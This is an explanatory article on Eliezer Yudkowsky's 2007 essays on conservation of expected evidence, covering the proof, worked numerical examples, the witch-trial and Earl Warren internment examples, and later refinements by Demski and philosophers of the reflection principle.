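# Eliezer Yudkowsky's "Conservation of Expected Evidence" (2007)

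## August 2007: the two posts, the proof and their place in the Sequences

Conservation of expected evidence is a rule of probability theory about how beliefs may change. The average of the beliefs someone might hold after seeing a piece of evidence, weighted by how probable each one is, must equal the belief they hold beforehand. An observation and its absence therefore can't both support the same claim. Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the name on 13 August 2007 in a short blog post, *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. A day earlier he had argued for a narrower version of the rule in *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, and the two posts make one argument. Yudkowsky claimed credit only for the phrase, and told a commenter that others had pointed out the rule before.

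Yudkowsky was then working on the theory of safe artificial intelligence at a small nonprofit, the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Both posts appeared on Overcoming Bias, a group blog that began in November 2006 with Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson as its main authors. According to the EA Forum's history of the site, Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning, in March 2009 and used his Overcoming Bias posts as its first content. The several hundred essays he wrote for the two blogs between 2006 and 2009 are called the Sequences because about half of them belonged to series on a common theme, according to LessWrong's *Original Sequences* page.

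The two posts belong to "Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions", a series that ran from 28 July to 11 September 2007 about answers that sound like explanations but rule nothing out. The post just before them was about hypotheses that permit every outcome. "Update Yourself Incrementally" followed on 14 August, and "Hindsight bias" followed on 16 August. The latter is about how people overestimate how well they could have predicted what they now know happened. The series' summary page on the Alignment Forum, a sister site of LessWrong, describes the series as probably the most important of the core sequences.

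In MIRI's *Rationality: From AI to Zombies* (2015), an ebook of around 340 of the essays, the two posts appear next to each other under a different part title, "Noticing Confusion". Readers have kept returning to them. LessWrong users reposted the Sequences for discussion in 2011, one essay a day, and an online group worked through "Noticing Confusion" in 2015. A weekly group still meets at Lighthaven, a venue in Berkeley. Garrett (2026), in *Lighthaven Sequences Reading Group #68*, invites newcomers and people who want a refresher. The group's announcement for 17 February 2026 links to both posts.

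### The vocabulary

Yudkowsky writes as a Bayesian, someone who treats a probability as a degree of belief and revises it by the rules of probability when new information arrives. Let H be a hypothesis and E an observation that either happens or does not. The prior, P(H), is the probability a person gives the hypothesis before looking. The posterior, P(H|E), is the probability they give it after seeing E. The likelihood, P(E|H), is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true. The posterior and the likelihood are easy to confuse. Most people with influenza have a fever, so the likelihood of fever given influenza is high, but plenty of fevers have other causes, so the posterior probability of influenza given a fever may be low.

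In this vocabulary, evidence is any observation that raises the probability of a hypothesis, and counterevidence is any observation that lowers it. This is much broader than the meaning in ordinary speech or a court of law, since even a rise from 0.500 to 0.501 counts. Whether the probability rises or falls depends on how likely the observation was under each competing hypothesis. Yudkowsky points out that a hypothesis can make an observation quite probable and still lose ground if a rival made it more probable. If two rival explanations each start at 0.5, and the first gave the observation an 80 percent chance while the second gave it 99 percent, the observation lowers the probability of the first to about 0.447.

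### A trial in which every answer proved guilt

Yudkowsky opens the second post with Friedrich Spee, a Jesuit priest who ministered to women accused of witchcraft in Germany. In 1631 Spee anonymously published *Cautio Criminalis, or a Book on Witch Trials*, an attack on the courts' methods. In Yudkowsky's retelling, a bad life proved the accused woman's guilt, but so did a good one, because witches pretend to be virtuous. Fear in prison was a sign of guilt, and so was calm, because witches put on a bold front. If she ran away on hearing of the accusation, she was guilty, and if she stayed, the devil had held her back. Spee's own account of torture follows the same pattern. In the extract *A Skeptic Looks at Witch Hunting*, he calls any accused woman who does not confess a fool, because the torture will eventually break her, and if it doesn't, the court will burn her alive as obstinate.

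An onlooker at one trial could easily miss the judge's error. If the prisoner is afraid, the judge says that the guilty have reason to be afraid, which is not absurd. The error is to count both fear and calm as evidence of guilt, and any single trial contains only one of these inferences. Spee had been confessor to many of the condemned, so he had met both. For Yudkowsky, this is why scientists write down their predictions before an experiment. They then have to commit to a reading of each possible result before they know which will occur.

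A judge could consistently hold that witches are afraid more often than innocent women, in which case fear is evidence of guilt and calm is evidence of innocence. The judge could also hold that they are afraid equally often, in which case neither is evidence either way. But the judge cannot consistently hold that both fear and calm raise the probability of guilt.

Yudkowsky makes the point by stating the converse of some bad arguments. Anyone who takes a virtuous life as evidence of witchcraft must accept a wicked life as evidence against it. Anyone who holds that God stays hidden to test people's faith must accept that the miracles in the Bible are evidence against God's existence. The other example, which opens the first post, is Earl Warren's 1942 testimony that the lack of sabotage by Japanese Americans was a sign of a Fifth Column, a hidden group inside a country that works for its enemy.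 The converses sound forced, and Yudkowsky asks readers to pay attention to that feeling.

### The proof

The derivation needs nothing beyond the elementary rules of probability. If H is true, then either it is true and E happens, or it is true and E does not happen. These cases do not overlap and there are no others, so their probabilities add up:

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not-E)

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one of them multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Applying that to each term gives

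P(H) = P(H|E)P(E) + P(H|not-E)P(not-E)

The left side is the prior. The right side is the expected value of the posterior, which is the sum of each possible posterior multiplied by the chance of ending up with it. The rule is that the two are equal.

One more step makes it easier to use. Since P(E) and P(not-E) add up to 1, the prior can also take the form P(H)P(E) + P(H)P(not-E). Subtracting this from both sides leaves

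0 = [P(H|E) − P(H)]P(E) + [P(H|not-E) − P(H)]P(not-E)

Each bracket is a change of belief. The changes, weighted by their probabilities, cancel out.

The first post's claim follows from this line. If seeing E would raise the probability of H, the first bracket is positive. As long as E is neither certain nor impossible, the second bracket must then be negative for the sum to be zero. So if E would be evidence for H, not observing E is evidence against H. Yudkowsky put it more briefly, saying that the prior is a weighted mix of the two posteriors and has to lie between them. The philosopher Alexander Pruss, who is not part of the LessWrong discussion, calls the same result a well-known theorem in *Absence of evidence is evidence of absence* (2016).

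The algebra is beyond dispute, but the equations describe one person's probabilities at one moment. A commenter whom Yudkowsky addresses as Barkley raised a real question about why they should also govern what that person believes after seeing the evidence. Yudkowsky answered that P(H|E), as held now, *should* describe the belief one will hold after seeing E. This is a norm for reasoners and does not follow from the algebra. He accepted it because of the threat of a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair to the person who takes them but together lose money whatever happens. Another commenter appealed to Cox's theorem, the result that, roughly, any sensible numerical measure of plausibility has to obey the laws of probability. Someone who rejects the norm can accept the equations and ignore the advice, but few of the people who argue about the posts do this.

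A commenter called Stuart raised a different worry, about the condition that E be a yes-or-no observation. Global warming should make Europe warmer on average, unless it diverts the Gulf Stream, in which case it should make Europe colder. It is nonsense to count any change of temperature as evidence for warming, but sound to count "warmer with the current intact, or colder with the current diverted". People often say something that sounds like the nonsense when they mean the sound version, and a witch-hunter could try the same move by counting either fear or suspicious calm. Yudkowsky replied that such extra details are legitimate if they are observable and specified in advance. The rule then applies to the longer description. Not-E now includes "colder with the current intact" or, in the witch-hunter's case, unsuspicious calm, and the cases in not-E, taken together, must count against the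 hypothesis.

### A worked example

A chemist is 90 percent sure of a theory. A certain solution will turn blue with probability 0.95 if the theory is right and 0.5 if it is wrong. In symbols, P(H) = 0.9, P(E|H) = 0.95 and P(E|not-H) = 0.5.

Of a thousand chemists in this position, the theory is right for 900, of whom 855 see blue and 45 do not. The theory is wrong for the other 100, of whom 50 see blue and 50 do not. So 905 chemists see blue, which makes P(E) = 0.905. The theory is right for 855 of those 905, or 94.5 percent, and for 45 of the 95 who do not see blue, or 47.4 percent.

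| Result | Probability | Posterior | Change from 0.9 | Change × probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 0.905 | 0.945 | +0.045 | +0.0405 |
| Not blue | 0.095 | 0.474 | −0.426 | −0.0405 |

The chemist will very probably become a little more confident, but there is a small chance that their confidence will collapse to below 50%. The last column adds up to zero. The chemist can think a rise is more likely than a fall, because the rule only requires the average change to be zero.

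### What the slogans mean

Much of the second post's influence comes from its phrasing. Its most quoted line is "for every expectation of evidence, there is an equal and opposite expectation of counterevidence". This echo of Newton's third law can mislead, because the two changes in belief are rarely equal. In the example, one is nearly ten times the size of the other. The size of each change multiplied by its probability is equal for both results, as the last column of the table shows. The Alignment Forum's entry on the rule gives this as D1·P(E) = −D2·P(not-E), where D1 and D2 are the changes that follow E and not-E. The result that is about ten times less probable must therefore move belief about ten times as far. Yudkowsky illustrated this in the comments with swans. If someone thinks all swans are white, seeing another white swan adds a tiny amount of confidence, while seeing a black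 one destroys nearly all of it.

Yudkowsky also calls the matter a zero-sum game, in which the only way to soften a possible failure is to give up some of the credit for a success. Suppose the chemist gets nervous and announces, before the experiment, that even a correct theory would turn the solution blue only 60 percent of the time. With the other numbers unchanged, a failure now lowers confidence from 0.9 to only about 0.878, but a success raises it to only about 0.915. Weighted by its probability, each change shrinks from 0.0405 to 0.009. If the chemist makes the same excuse *after* the solution fails to turn blue, but would have taken full credit if it had, the chemist is doing what Spee's judges did.

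*Conservation of Expected Evidence* also claims that one can seek evidence to test a theory but never to confirm it. Choosing an experiment means choosing an E, and for every E the expected posterior equals the prior, P(H). A commenter on the post explained well why experiments are still useful. Someone who is 50 percent sure that a ball is under a cup can lift the cup, and will then be at either 0 or 100 percent. The average is still 50, but the possible posteriors are far apart, which is what makes the test good. A useless test, such as tossing a coin to find out about the ball, leaves both posteriors equal to the prior.

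Some commenters found an exception to the wording that does not affect the formula. One of them offered the theory "I will post this comment" and confirmed it by posting. When the observation is the person's own choice, a plan can raise the probability of the hypothesis. Yudkowsky's slogan is about facts that the investigator's decisions do not determine, such as whether someone is a witch, or most facts in chemistry.

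Last, merely expecting evidence should not change a belief. The chemist is 90.5 percent sure of seeing blue, which would support the theory, but that is no reason to raise the prior of 0.9 in advance. The prior is already the weighted average of the posteriors for both results, so raising it would count the likely success twice. If the chemist works out the possible posteriors and finds that they average 0.93, there is a mistake somewhere, and if it is in the prior, the chemist should move to 0.93 now. As the Alignment Forum entry puts it, "Once you know your destination, you are already there."

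### Why a missing fossil counts for so little

The theorem determines which way an absence of evidence moves belief, but not how far. In *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, Yudkowsky uses fossils, which form rarely, to show how small the shift can be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a species has an even chance of having existed. If it did exist, there is a 1 percent chance that someone would have found a fossil of it by now, and if it did not, there is no chance. Finding a fossil would prove that the species existed. Not finding one is evidence against its existence, as the theorem requires, but very weak evidence, lowering the probability from 0.5 to about 0.497.

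People who reject evolution because of "gaps in the fossil record" treat a missing fossil as strong evidence, even though the theory gave only weak reason to expect a find in that particular gap and many strong positive finds are already on record. Yudkowsky adds that this changes if there are no positive finds at all. Small absences add up. In the invented case, 300 independent searches, each with a 1 percent chance of success, would bring the probability below 5 percent if they all failed. Yudkowsky's own example of an absence worth worrying about is the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that nobody has seen any sign of other civilisations in such a large and old universe.

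The effect can also be zero. A commenter remarked that looking up at night with the naked eye and seeing no planets around other stars is no evidence about whether they exist. That is right, or very nearly right. We would be just as likely to see none whether or not they exist, so the theorem's condition that E would have raised the probability of H is not met. Pruss thinks the old saying that absence of evidence is *not* evidence of absence is best understood as a warning that the evidence may be extremely weak.

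Brewer (2024), in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, examines the geological case more closely. On what Brewer calls the Probabilistic View, an absence counts as evidence when finding something was highly expected. Scientists who study the deep past seldom have such expectations, yet they routinely argue from absences. Brewer's explanation is that these arguments give them a framework for investigating auxiliary hypotheses, the assumptions that connect a claim about the past with what should be in the ground today. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's theorem, which holds for weak expectations as well as strong ones. But it suggests that an absence can be useful to a working scientist because of the questions it raises, and a posterior of 0.497 does not capture that usefulness.

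The theorem also doesn't determine which of two observations is the evidence and which the counterevidence. That depends on the likelihoods, which have to come from knowledge of the case. In the 2007 version of the first post, Yudkowsky wrote that the probability of seeing no sabotage if there is a Fifth Column "cannot be as large" as the probability of seeing none if there is no Fifth Column. The later version has "won't be as large". "Cannot" makes the claim sound like a matter of logic, but it is a judgement about how saboteurs behave, as "won't" suggests, and could be wrong.

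## Earl Warren's 1942 testimony and the dispute over the example

Earl Warren, then attorney general of California, spoke about sabotage to a committee of the House of Representatives in San Francisco on 21 February 1942, eleven weeks after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. Two days before the hearing, President Roosevelt had signed Executive Order 9066, which let military commanders exclude anyone they chose from areas they designated. The committee, led by the California congressman John Tolan, was collecting views on what to do about "enemy aliens" on the Pacific coast.

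Warren praised the president's order in *National Defense Migration*, the committee's hearing record. He wanted the army to decide whom to exclude, including citizens, without review by a civilian panel. About 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry, most of them American citizens, lost their homes and liberty under the policy. A congressional commission that reviewed the episode in the early 1980s found no documented act of sabotage, espionage or fifth-column activity by Japanese Americans on the West Coast. Warren became governor in 1943 and Chief Justice of the United States in 1953. In his posthumous memoirs, he wrote that he deeply regretted the removal order and his own testimony in favour of it.

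### The transcript and Dawes's version

Yudkowsky took the story from *Rational Choice in an Uncertain World*, a textbook by the psychologist Robyn Dawes. In Dawes's telling, a questioner at Governor Warren's testimony points out that Japanese Americans have so far committed no sabotage or espionage. Warren responds that this lack is the most ominous sign of all, and that it convinces him, more than perhaps any other factor, that the sabotage to come is "timed just like Pearl Harbor was timed".

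The quotation is close to the record, but Dawes gets the setting wrong. Warren was not yet governor, which is a harmless slip. More importantly, Warren raised the lack of sabotage himself, partway through a long statement, whereas in Dawes's account a questioner confronts him with it and he improvises an answer. Warren brought it up because he thought people were drawing the wrong conclusion from it. He complained that many Californians and some officials believed that since there had been no sabotage, the enemy had planned none. The chairman mentioned the subject only afterwards, and he agreed with Warren. He suggested that the saboteurs "would be fools to tip their hands now", and Warren answered, "Exactly."

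The passages that Dawes left out matter more to the logic. Shortly before the famous remark, Warren said that anyone who assumed the enemy had no such plans was living in "a fool's paradise", since fifth-column activity was an integral part of how all the Axis powers fought and they had "unquestionably" planned it for California. So he had already said he was certain that sabotage was coming before he mentioned that none had occurred. Dawes's ellipsis also omits France, Denmark and Norway, which Warren listed with Pearl Harbor as places where the enemy had chosen its moment. In the full sentence, the lack of sabotage convinces Warren of the *timing* of attacks that he already expects.

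Right after his "Exactly", Warren said that if there had been any scattered sabotage in the previous two months, the public and the federal authorities would have been so alert that the enemy "could not possibly have any real fifth column activities" when the day came. Under Yudkowsky's test of stating the converse, someone who takes the lack of sabotage as a sign of a coordinated strike must take scattered sabotage as a sign against one. Warren volunteered much the same view, that sabotage now would have made a coordinated strike less likely, though his reason was the defenders' alertness and not what sabotage would reveal about the attackers.

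### Two hypotheses or three

Yudkowsky grants that a Japanese American Fifth Column might delay its sabotage. But he argues that, however likely such a delay is, an absence of sabotage is even more likely if no Fifth Column exists. The absence must therefore count against a Fifth Column, and Warren can't use it as support for one.

If the likelihoods are as he says, the conclusion follows, though the effect may be as small as that of a missing fossil.

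Many of the commenters who objected thought that two hypotheses were too few. One of them listed three: nobody in the group, or almost nobody, will attempt sabotage; some will, but without any organisation; or a disciplined covert group can choose when and where to strike. Unorganised saboteurs have no particular reason to wait, so eleven weeks without sabotage count heavily against the second hypothesis. The probability it loses must shift to the other two, and some of it may go to the disciplined group.

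In an example with invented numbers, the authorities have a 0.99 chance of seeing no sabotage if there are no saboteurs. The chance is below 1 because they might mistake an accident for sabotage.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of no sabotage | Posterior after no sabotage | Posterior after sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No saboteurs | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.02 |
| Unorganised saboteurs | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.94 |
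| Disciplined group | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.26 | 0.04 |

Multiplying each prior by the chance beside it gives 0.495, 0.06 and 0.19. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.745, gives the posteriors after no sabotage. The probability of a disciplined group rises from 0.20 to 0.26, as Warren's defenders say it should, but the probability of saboteurs of some kind (the last two rows together) falls from 0.50 to 0.34, in line with Yudkowsky's argument.

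One commenter could not see how the same fact could support both a disciplined group and no saboteurs at all. Both can become more probable if unorganised saboteurs become less probable. The theorem holds in every row. For instance, the probability of a disciplined group has a 0.745 chance of rising to about 0.255 and a 0.255 chance of falling to about 0.039, and the weighted average is the prior of 0.20.

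In this example, whether Yudkowsky's premise about likelihoods is true depends only on what "Fifth Column" means. If it means saboteurs of any kind, the chance of no sabotage is 0.50 with a Fifth Column and 0.99 without one, so the premise is true. If it means only the disciplined group, the chance is 0.95 with one and about 0.69 without one, because "no Fifth Column" now includes the unorganised saboteurs. The premise is then false, and the lack of sabotage is evidence *for* a Fifth Column. Probability theory doesn't determine which meaning to use, but the usual one is arguably closer to the disciplined group.

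Anyone who defends Warren in this way must also accept the last column of the table, where sabotage would have cut the probability of a disciplined group from 0.20 to 0.04. A commenter added that a few small, clumsy acts of sabotage would count against a disciplined group, while a large coordinated strike would be strong evidence for one. As in the Gulf Stream case, that is consistent as long as sabotage counts against the group on average. Another commenter gave the example of the Mafia. A very high crime rate can be a sign that the Mafia is strong in a neighbourhood, and so can a very low one, since the Mafia may keep order on its own streets. An ordinary crime rate must then be a sign that the Mafia is weak.

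The word "ominous" allows a further defence. A commenter took Warren to mean that the expected harm from doing nothing had gone up, not that saboteurs had become more probable. In the example, the lack of sabotage lowers the probability of unorganised saboteurs by about 0.22 and raises that of a disciplined group by about 0.055. If a coordinated strike would do more than about four times as much damage as scattered sabotage, the expected damage rises even though the probability of any saboteurs falls. Warren did think the difference was large, and told the committee that organised sabotage during an air raid, or even during a long blackout, could set back the war effort far more than Pearl Harbor had.

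### What counts as evidence

Part of the dispute in the post's comments was over the meaning of "evidence". Some commenters insisted that sabotage and its absence could both be evidence for a Fifth Column, but they turned out to mean that both were compatible with one. One of them imagined choosing lunch by tossing a coin. Heads gives a 3/4 chance of a tuna sandwich and a 1/4 chance of chicken, and tails gives a 3/4 chance of turkey and a 1/4 chance of chicken. Chicken is compatible with both heads and tails, but it isn't evidence for either in Yudkowsky's sense, because someone who sees the chicken sandwich should still think heads and tails equally likely.

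Another reply illustrated the theorem with an everyday example. A parent sends a spouse to check whether little Timmy has gone to bed. The spouse, too tired to climb the stairs, reports that Timmy may or may not have. If both possibilities were evidence that Timmy was staying up late, the parent ought to become more suspicious after learning nothing.

Once the commenters had settled the vocabulary, they disagreed mostly about Warren. Tom McCabe, an early critic in the thread, thought it obvious that people would have treated any sabotage as more evidence for keeping Japanese Americans locked up, not as reassurance, and compared this to a witch trial. This is a plausible guess about something that never happened. Another commenter wished that someone had asked Warren what he would accept as evidence that there was no Fifth Column. Warren's remark about scattered sabotage doesn't answer that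 question, since it concerns only a coordinated strike.

A different part of the testimony lends McCabe some support. Congressman Arnold asked whether there was any way to know if a particular Japanese American was loyal, and Warren said there was none. He said officials could judge Germans and Italians by how they had lived, but with the Japanese "we cannot form any opinion that we believe to be sound". Yet he then offered a sign of disloyalty. He had asked about forty district attorneys and forty sheriffs whether any Japanese person had ever given them information about subversive activities. All of them said no, which he called "almost unbelievable". Their answers are easier to believe if there was little to report. And if failing to inform is a sign of disloyalty, informing must be a sign of loyalty, so officials would have had a way to learn something about a person's loyalty. Warren's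 argument here is closer to the reasoning of Spee's witch-trial judges than the remark Dawes chose.

Commenters also debated the timing of the predicted attack. Warren said that California was approaching "an invisible deadline" and that nobody knew when it would come. Under such a theory, the lack of sabotage can remain unsurprising indefinitely. One critic asked whether 200 years without sabotage would make us certain that an attack was coming. A defender suggested a six-month limit, and the critic agreed that this would make the claim testable.

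### Whether the fault was in the prior

The longest exchange ended close to agreement. The defender had argued that Warren started with such a high probability of saboteurs that the lack of sabotage barely reduced it, and that the only question left was how competent they were. In the invented example, someone who rules out "no saboteurs" from the beginning raises the probability of the disciplined group from 40 to 76 percent after the eleven weeks without sabotage. Warren sounds like such a person, because he told the committee that "the only reason" California had escaped disaster was that the enemy had set a different date. That statement excludes the correct explanation, that there were no saboteurs, which on any reasonable numbers made the lack of sabotage at least as likely as Warren's explanation did.

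The critic replied with rough figures that implied a surprise attack was very improbable. The defender found them about right and conceded that Warren had probably made some mistake in reaching his own numbers. But the mistake came before the words that Dawes quotes, so the defender concluded that the quotation is not a clear real-life example of the fallacy. That seems the better reading of the transcript, where Warren argues on other grounds that the plot exists and uses the lack of sabotage mainly to argue about its timing. LessWrong users have continued to object to the example. A post on the site from 13 July 2025, "against that one rationalist mashal about japanese fifth-columnists" (*mashal* is Hebrew for "parable"), links to Yudkowsky's essay.

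A commenter called Frank suggested that officials had secret information about a Japanese spy network, which might have justified Warren's prior. He said it came from informants and from MAGIC, the American programme that decoded Japanese diplomatic messages. Another commenter replied that Warren certainly did not know about MAGIC. Warren's testimony supports the reply, at least for intelligence of that kind. He complained at length that Washington had told state and local officers to pass everything to the FBI and investigate nothing themselves, and that the postal authorities would not even give them the names of registered aliens.

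Warren did have maps on which California's district attorneys had marked the land that Japanese people owned or occupied. Much of it lay near airfields, railways, highways, power lines, oil fields, reservoirs or beaches where an enemy could land. With a list that long, most farmers in a coastal county would live near something on it, whether they were spies or not. Warren's best answer was in the written statement he sent in afterwards, which said that the Santa Ynez Valley had equally good land but no strategic installations and no Japanese residents. One such valley is weak evidence, since immigrant farmers often settle near people they know. When Arnold asked whether the Japanese might simply have been shrewd investors, Warren said "that could be" but added that he was inclined to doubt it.

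Warren also argued in his written statement that Japanese associations in California were so closely connected that their leaders could direct sabotage across the state. His longest example was a 1939 dispute at a Los Angeles produce market, in which one association stopped Japanese merchants from raising their commission. The dispute is some evidence of organisation, but it falls far short of showing that the merchants would commit sabotage on orders.

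Roosevelt had received a very different assessment in October 1941, when John Franklin Carter, a journalist who ran a small intelligence operation for him, passed on findings about Japanese Americans from an investigator, Curtis Munson. According to the extracts in *Munson Memos*, Munson had found no evidence that widespread anti-American activity was a danger. He thought the Japanese were in more danger from white people than white people were from them.

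Munson's finding undermines the inference from the lack of sabotage as well as the high prior. The lack of sabotage makes the disciplined group more probable only if *unorganised* sabotage was a serious possibility to begin with. If the table's prior for unorganised saboteurs is 0.02 instead of 0.30, and the difference goes to "no saboteurs", eleven weeks without sabotage reduce the probability of the disciplined group from 0.20 to about 0.197. Warren's argument therefore assumes that ordinary Japanese Americans would probably have committed sabotage by then unless someone was holding them back. A commenter objected that they had no record of sabotage, and that there was no reason to expect them to be more loyal to their parents' country than to their own.

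When LessWrong reposted the essay in 2011, a commenter on *[SEQ RERUN] Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* reached a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. The lack of sabotage is about equally likely whether there is a secretive Fifth Column or none at all, so it hardly changes the odds between them. Which is more probable then depends on the priors, and the commenter thought a secretive Fifth Column was almost certainly less probable than none.

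Even if the lack of sabotage had been good evidence of a disciplined group, it would not have justified Warren's policy. He wanted the military to be able to remove a whole population, and by his own count almost 100,000 Japanese people lived in California, two-thirds of them born in America. As one commenter pointed out, a policy that severe would need strong evidence that support for a Fifth Column was widespread, and it is hard to find plausible priors under which a lack of sabotage suggests that. A small group can keep a secret and wait for a signal, but the more people are in on the plan, the harder it is to explain why none of them acted early.

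## 2008 to 2020: how the rule was taught, corrected and extended

After 2007 the rule also circulated in shorter forms than Yudkowsky's post. LessWrong's old wiki had an entry, *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, that derived the rule in a few lines and then advised that anyone who can anticipate updating in a particular direction "should just go ahead and update now". The entry's last sentence added that a low probability of strong evidence one way must balance a high probability of weak evidence the other way. Taken literally, the advice conflicts with that sentence. As the chemist's case showed, a likely rise in a belief is a reason to raise it now only if the *average* of the possible posteriors is also higher than the current belief.

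Two years after the 2011 rerun of the Sequences, people were also using the posts to teach offline. Patheos' *Conceding a Point is Not a Slippery Slope* (2013), written by a blogger attending a "Rationality Camp" that June, recommended both posts and added numbers to the Warren story. In its example, someone is 50 percent sure of a Fifth Column, but would become 90 percent sure after an act of sabotage and 60 percent sure after a month without one. Both figures are above 50, so 50 is too low a starting estimate. The blogger added that 60 is also too low, and that this person should keep raising the estimate until they are unsure which direction would make it more accurate. That last step is slightly wrong, because a correct estimate can still be more likely to move one way than the other. If sabotage has a one in ten chance, the right prior is 63 percent, and there is a 90 percent chance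 that it will fall to 60.

One of the camp's exercises applied more directly to people who think of themselves as rational. A stranger at a party who believes in astrology talks to you for a while and then correctly guesses your birth month and year. You reply that studies have shown that people can't pick out their own horoscopes, and that the stranger may have looked you up. The blogger answered that astrology is still slightly more likely to be true than before the guess, since a wrong guess would have counted against it. You can concede that and add that the guess is nowhere near enough to change your mind.

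### The textbook theorem and the reflection principle

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, wrote *Eliezer's sequences and mainstream academia* (2012) to correct the impression that the Sequences were more original than they are. He sorted the essays by how easily a reader might miss their academic precedents. He put both 2007 posts in the "obviously connected" group and referred readers to any textbook on Bayesian probability theory. He thought most of the content of the Sequences was probably original, but this theorem was not.

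LessWrong's current entry on the rule gives two of its older names, the law of total expectation and the law of iterated expectations. For any uncertain quantity X and any observation Y, the law is

E[ E[X|Y] ] = E[X]

where E[X] is the average value of X, weighted by probability, and E[X|Y] is that average after someone learns Y. If X is 1 when a hypothesis is true and 0 when it is false, its average is just the probability of the hypothesis, and the law turns into Yudkowsky's equation. The general form also covers amounts. A baker who expects to sell 40 loaves tomorrow can't expect tonight's weather forecast to change that figure on average, though it may well change it. Mathematicians call a sequence of estimates with this property a martingale.

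In philosophy the nearest ancestor is the reflection principle, which Bas van Fraassen proposed in "Belief and the Will" (1984). As Spohn (2023) puts it, given that your probabilities tomorrow will be such and such, your conditional probabilities today should be the same. In symbols,

P_today(H | P_tomorrow(H) = r) = r

Averaging over all possible values of r shows that today's probability equals the expected value of tomorrow's. This claim, which Barkley questioned in 2007, is about the opinion a person will actually have after seeing the evidence. It resembles Yudkowsky's rule but is stronger, and the two coincide only under certain conditions.

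First, the proposition must stay fixed. "The next bus will be late" refers to a different bus every ten minutes, so a person can consistently expect its probability to rise at rush hour. Second, the person needs a complete list of the possible observations, with a probability for each. If the chemist's list contains only "blue" and "clear", and the flask explodes, the chemist's posterior was not included in the average. Third, the person must expect to update by Bayes's rule on what they observe and to retain what they already know.

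Memory loss breaks the third condition. Someone who had soup for lunch today is certain of it. A year from now they will have forgotten, and if they eat soup one day in ten, they will give "I had soup that day" a probability of about 0.1. They can foresee this drop almost perfectly, but it would be absurd to start doubting now that they had soup. Drunkenness is similar. A guest who knows that drinking will make them feel sure by midnight that they can drive safely should hand over their car keys at eight, not become more confident about their driving. The algebra still holds in both cases, because the future belief is not one of the posteriors that it averages.

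Philosophers raised such cases early. Van Fraassen (1995) reported that critics of the reflection principle mostly used examples resembling the story of Ulysses, who knew in advance that the sirens' song would impair his judgement. Van Fraassen answered them with a new defence of the principle that did not rely on Dutch books. According to Spohn, philosophers now know that the principle holds only under restrictions, but have no clear account of how to amend it.

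### Demski's corrections

Even someone who meets all these conditions can misapply the rule. In *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2019), MIRI researcher Abram Demski collected such errors, several from personal experience.

The simplest mistake is to believe that you can't predict the direction of your next update. Demski's counterexample is a universal law that you already mostly believe, which works like Yudkowsky's swans. Suppose you are 95 percent sure of the law, and a certain test would expose it half the time if it were false. There is a 97.5 percent chance that your confidence will rise to 97.4 percent and a 2.5 percent chance that it will fall to zero. Since your confidence is bound to rise if the law is true, you can be at least as sure of a rise as you are of the law. The rule constrains the direction and size of updates together, and constrains direction alone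 only in symmetric cases. Editors of the wiki entry moved its remark about size from the last line to the first paragraph, but the advice to update now is still there. The edit history of *Conservation of Expected Evidence* on the Alignment Forum has Demski's post under "Notable Posts".

LessWrong readers had been discussing the slogan "yes requires the possibility of no", meaning that a test is worthless if it can only give one answer. Demski thinks this is usually good advice but can mislead. For example, Demski sometimes looks around, seriously considers whether this is a dream, and concludes with great confidence that it isn't. Demski almost never gets as far as running this check in a dream, so it can't return the answer "dreaming", but passing it is still excellent evidence of being awake.

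To see why, write O for "I observed E". The correct equation is

P(H) = P(H|O)P(O) + P(H|not-O)P(not-O)

and not-O covers everything other than observing E, including never having looked. It isn't the same as observing the opposite of E. With invented numbers, take a person who is awake two-thirds of the time, runs the check in a tenth of their waking moments and never runs it asleep. Passing it takes the probability of being awake from 0.667 to 1. Not having passed it lowers the probability only to 0.643, because most waking moments go by without a check. The books balance, and no "no" was needed, only silence. Demski's other example is from logic. The axioms of set theory could in principle prove their own inconsistency, but they could not prove their consistency unless they were inconsistent. A proof of inconsistency would still be decisive. Demski is sure of the mathematics and only moderately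 confident about the dream.

The same equation applies to arguments from someone who argues for only one side. In an earlier essay, "The Bottom Line", Yudkowsky described a clever arguer who writes down the conclusion that the highest bidder has paid for, then fills the page above it with arguments. The quality of those arguments can't make the conclusion any truer. Demski concluded from this that a listener should work out why the arguer holds the conclusion and ignore everything else, and lived by that idea for a long time. But it would also require a listener to ignore a valid mathematical proof from anyone who had never looked for a disproof, which Demski calls "bonkers".

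Demski's better method is to estimate how convincing a case this arguer could make anyway, and then update on the difference. Suppose a lawyer who mentions only favourable facts can build a strong case 60 percent of the time if the client is in the right and 20 percent of the time if not. Starting from even odds, a strong case should raise the listener's belief to 75 percent, and a weak one should lower it to 33 percent, even though every fact in it favours the client. Weighted by how likely each case is, these average to 50 percent, as conservation of expected evidence requires. In practice the hard part is estimating how often the lawyer could build a strong case in each situation, and Demski doesn't explain how to do that.

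The opposite mistake is to think that a person who can't give a reason must be wrong. The rule seems to imply this, because a good reason would have raised the listener's belief. Demski objects, with moderate confidence, that people often have good grounds they can't put into words, and that among people who trust each other, dismissing such claims will often push belief the wrong way. The theorem does require the listener's belief to fall somewhat when the speaker gives no reason. But if people can rarely explain their reasons even for true claims, the fall is small, and hearing the claim may already have raised the listener's belief by more.

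Demski also rejects using the rule to argue for general modesty. The argument is that most people who trust their own reasoning over the experts' are overconfident, so perhaps everyone should lower their confidence in their own conclusions in advance. When Yudkowsky defended disagreeing with experts, someone asked him, "But then what do you say to the Republican?", meaning an opponent who is just as sure of *their* reasoning. Demski replies that people have to apply the rule to the details of their reasoning, not to the broad category "people who think they reason well". By analogy, if someone who is awake decides to doubt that they are awake, this does not help anyone who is dreaming.

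### Why more evidence should help

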